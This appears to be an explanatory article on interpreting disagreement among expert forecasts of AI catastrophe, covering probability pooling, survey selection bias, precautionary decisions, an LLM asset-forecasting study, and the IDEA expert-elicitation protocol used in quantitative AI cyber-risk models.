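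This works only if we know what probability the forecasters started from. Suppose three people each give catastrophe a 1 percent chance, again from independent evidence. If they started from even odds, each has found reassuring evidence, and combining it gives a probability of about one in a million. If they started from 0.1 percent, each has found a reason to worry, and combining their evidence gives about 51 percent. Forecasters on ordinary questions can use resolved outcomes to learn how far to extremize, but no comparable record exists for global catastrophes. The experts have also read many of the same papers, so their evidence is far from independent.

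### When disagreement lowers the risk

Even with a linear pool, disagreement can make the risk look higher or lower, depending on what the forecasters disagree about. Suppose Ada thinks the hazard, the rate at which AI causes catastrophes, is 0.1 percent a year, and Ben thinks it is 5 percent. With a constant hazard h, the chance of at least one catastrophe in T years is

1 − e^(−hT)

Over 75 years, this is 7 percent for Ada and 98 percent for Ben, which average 52 percent.

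If they had instead agreed on the average of their hazards, 2.55 percent a year, the risk would be 85 percent. If each had moved by the same factor, they would have met at the geometric mean, 0.71 percent a year, and the risk would be 41 percent. Their disagreement therefore makes the future look safer than the first compromise would, but more dangerous than the second.

The period also matters:

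| Period | Average of Ada's and Ben's risks | Risk at the average hazard | Risk at the geometric mean hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| 75 years | 52% | 85% | 41% |
| 300 years | 63% | nearly 100% | 88% |

Over one year, the average risk and the risk at the average hazard are almost the same. Over 300 years, the divided forecast is lower than either compromise, because Ben's risk can't exceed 100 percent while Ada's forecast still leaves a good chance that nothing happens.

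The 85 percent figure also leaves out what people would learn along the way. Suppose we trust Ada and Ben equally today and 20 years pass without a catastrophe. Ada had given that outcome a probability of 98 percent and Ben 37 percent, so the weight on Ben's view should fall from 50 to 27 percent. The average hazard then falls from 2.55 to about 1.4 percent a year.

### Why the experts disagree

The obvious explanation for the spread is that nobody knows enough. Grace and colleagues make this point about their own survey, noting that when answers differ widely, few can be close to the truth. But this lack of knowledge isn't evidence that the danger is greater than the average forecast. Experts who know just as little can also agree, if they all start from the same plausible but mistaken argument.

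In the 2023 survey, 55 percent of AI researchers said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Yet respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. Thinking about the subject may reveal real dangers, or people who are already worried may spend more time thinking about it. The survey results are consistent with both explanations.

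The same selection problem affects whole professions. Grace and colleagues report that in the 2022 tournament, the median forecast of extinction from AI was 4.75 percent among specialists in existential risk and 2 percent among experts on nuclear and biological risks. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely probably won't make a career of studying it. A survey that includes more specialists in existential risk will probably show a wider spread of forecasts, even if the danger from AI hasn't changed.

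80,000 Hours describes similar biases in forecasts of AGI. The heads of AI companies know most about the next generation of systems, but they were optimistic enough about AI to lead such companies, and they have money to raise. Forecasters on Metaculus seem unusually interested in AI, while the tournament's superforecasters knew less about it. Incentives could bias forecasts of catastrophe in either direction, since a company might stress the danger to make its product seem powerful or play it down to avoid regulation. Anonymity doesn't correct selection bias, but the University of Queensland (2026) says it limited the influence of individual interests in the Delphi study, which kept its experts' answers anonymous in all three rounds.

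### The case for precaution

People can have good reasons to act on a small chance of catastrophe without treating disagreement as evidence. American aviation rules, for example, require that a failure that prevents an aircraft from flying on and landing safely happen less than once in a billion flight hours, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). For a ten-hour flight, the limit is one in 100 million. Suppose one engineer in a thousand thinks an aeroplane has a 1 percent chance of such a failure on that flight, and the others think it has none. The average is one in 100,000, which is a thousand times the limit. Although the engineers almost completely agree, the aeroplane should stay on the ground because the stakes are so high.

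A passenger can usually take another flight, so he loses little by being cautious. Slowing AI development has greater downsides because it also delays the benefits, and a country or company that slows down alone may simply fall behind. How much precaution is worthwhile therefore depends on its downsides and effectiveness, as well as on the probability and size of the catastrophe.

Disagreement can still affect the decision, because it may be possible to find out who is right. Suppose a regulator could spend $30 billion to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion. With either of the five-member panels described above, the expected loss is $20 billion, so she wouldn't spend the money. Now suppose a study could show which member of the divided panel is right, and she trusts all five equally. There is an 80 percent chance she will learn that the risk is 5 percent and spend nothing,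 which contributes $4 billion to her expected cost. There is a 20 percent chance she will learn that the risk is 80 percent and spend the $30 billion, which contributes $6 billion. Her expected cost falls from $20 billion to $10 billion, so the study is worth up to $10 billion to her.

If a catastrophe might come before the study is finished, she has a reason to take temporary precautions, because she can cancel them later but can't undo the catastrophe. This argument holds only if there is a realistic chance of settling the dispute. In the adversarial collaboration, the best question the organisers found would have closed only about 5 percent of the gap between the sceptics and the worried group by 2030.

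A regulator may also decide to plan for the higher estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, suggests that setting limits on acceptable risk may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates. If the regulator uses the highest estimate, the united panel's figure is 20 percent and the divided panel's is 80 percent. Disagreement then leads to stricter limits because the regulator has chosen to be cautious, not because a catastrophe is more likely.

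### Tests on markets and weather

No one seems to have published a test of whether disagreement among AI experts predicts harm. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of forecasts, including those of German manufacturers, whose disagreement rose before production fell.

Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, studied disagreement among AI systems that forecast asset prices. Seven "advisers", all versions of Google's Gemini model, were told to reason in different ways, such as looking for accounting problems or economic cycles. In each of four rounds in 2026, they forecast the returns of 232 assets, mostly shares, over roughly three months. Ramdowar sorted the 928 outcomes by how much the advisers had disagreed, then compared the average error of their pooled forecast with the error of predicting that the price wouldn't change.

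| Disagreement among advisers | Error of the pooled forecast | Error of predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.3 points | 9.9 points |
| Second quarter | 13.1 points | 13.1 points |
| Third quarter | 16.1 points | 15.8 points |
| Highest quarter | 21.1 points | 21.2 points |

Both the pooled forecast and a forecast of no change, which used no advice, were twice as far off when the advisers disagreed most as when they disagreed least. The advisers had disagreed most about assets whose prices were already volatile, and an investor could have seen that volatility in the price charts. The least volatile quarter of assets had an average error of 8.0 points, compared with 10.3 points for the quarter with the least disagreement. Once Ramdowar accounted for volatility and a few other features of the assets, disagreement had no clear relationship with the size of the error.

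Whether agreement among advisers went with greater accuracy also depended on the pooling rule. When at least six advisers agreed on whether a price would rise, fall or stay flat, the direction of their average forecast was right 53 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent when fewer agreed. Taking the direction from a majority vote instead of the average raised the accuracy with less agreement to 54 percent, which eliminated the advantage of consensus.

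The study has serious limits. Ramdowar founded the company that runs the platform, chose the analyses after an initial look at the data, and had only four overlapping periods. Without the first period, volatility was no better than disagreement at identifying the assets with small forecast errors. The typical forecast was for a change of only about 3 points, so the pooled forecast could never do much better or worse than predicting no change. Seven versions of one model are also more likely to share a mistake than seven people are.

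The results are still a useful warning for anyone who hopes to test whether AI experts' disagreement signals risk. Experts probably disagree more about fast-moving parts of AI, where any forecast is likely to miss. A fair test would have to check whether disagreement predicts errors better than the recent pace of change does. It would also need to measure harm separately from error. The best-performing asset in Ramdowar's sample gained 206 percent, so the forecast for it must have been badly wrong, even though its owners profited.

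Weather forecasters have made the spread of forecasts more useful by running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions, or using several models, and looking at how far the forecasts diverge. Jackson and colleagues describe combining these forecasts through Bayesian model averaging, a linear pool that gives more weight to models with better predictive records. In weather forecasting, this method has produced well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the raw collection of forecasts.

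This works because meteorologists get new outcomes every day and can use them to adjust the weights and ranges. Someone forecasting a global AI catastrophe has no comparable record of outcomes. Even a reliable spread of weather forecasts measures uncertainty about what will happen, not how bad it will be. If every run of the model shows a hurricane hitting the same city, the forecasts agree, but the city is in great danger.

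Smaller harms would be easier to study than global catastrophes because they recur. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also forecast the cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Researchers could check each year whether wider disagreement had come before unexpectedly high losses. They would have only a handful of outcomes by 2031, however, and reported losses also depend on how many victims come forward.

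### How risk modellers use disagreement

People who build quantitative models of AI risk use disagreement to decide what to investigate. Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI split the risk of a cyberattack into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They ask experts to estimate each value, assuming that attackers have an AI system that can solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty.

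They collect the answers with the IDEA protocol, a version of the Delphi method whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first studies the material and answers alone. For each value, she gives the lowest and highest plausible figures, her best guess, and how confident she is that the truth lies within her range. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence.

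The organisers then compare the answers, using medians at this stage so that outliers don't dominate, and steer the discussion towards the values on which experts disagree most. The experts don't have to reach a consensus. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study that used the protocol, the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous language, encourage critical thinking and share evidence. If two experts disagree because one counts an attack as successful when the intruder gets in and the other only when the victim pays, a short conversation can settle it. After the discussion, everyone answers again in private.

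For the final result, Murray and colleagues use a linear pool with equal weights. A computer repeatedly picks one expert at random and draws every value in the model from that person's answers. This keeps related answers together, since an expert who is pessimistic about one part of an attack may be pessimistic about the others. Suppose Ada expects 100 attacks with a 1 percent success rate, and Ben expects 1,000 with a 10 percent success rate. Ada's answers imply one successful attack and Ben's imply 100, for an average of 50.5. Averaging the number of attacks and the success rates separately would give 550 × 5.5 percent, or about 30.

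*Scalable Delphi* (2026) notes that other methods give more weight to experts who have performed well before. These methods need questions that have known answers and test the same skill, and such questions are hard to find for new kinds of attack.

The protocol takes a lot of work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied it with nine cybersecurity experts. A model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses required estimates of ten values at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to provide 50 sets of estimates and reasons. Murray and colleagues say a single model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

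When disagreement remains after the second round, the modellers can work out which disputes affect the result most. Suppose the experts' estimates range from 10 to 100 for the number of attackers and from 40 to 60 percent for the success rate. Settling the first dispute could change the expected damage tenfold, while settling the second could change it by half at most, so the number of attackers is the better subject for further research. Jackson and colleagues point out that modellers can leave some disputes open. Two models may give very different figures for annual damage and still rank the safeguards in the same order, which is enough for someone deciding which to fund first.

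Experts may give similar estimates of a value even though none of them is very confident, and looking only at disagreement would miss this uncertainty. Murray and colleagues therefore also test how strongly the upper estimates of risk depend on the uncertainty in each value, including the ranges given by individual experts. This can direct research towards questions on which the experts agree but are unsure.
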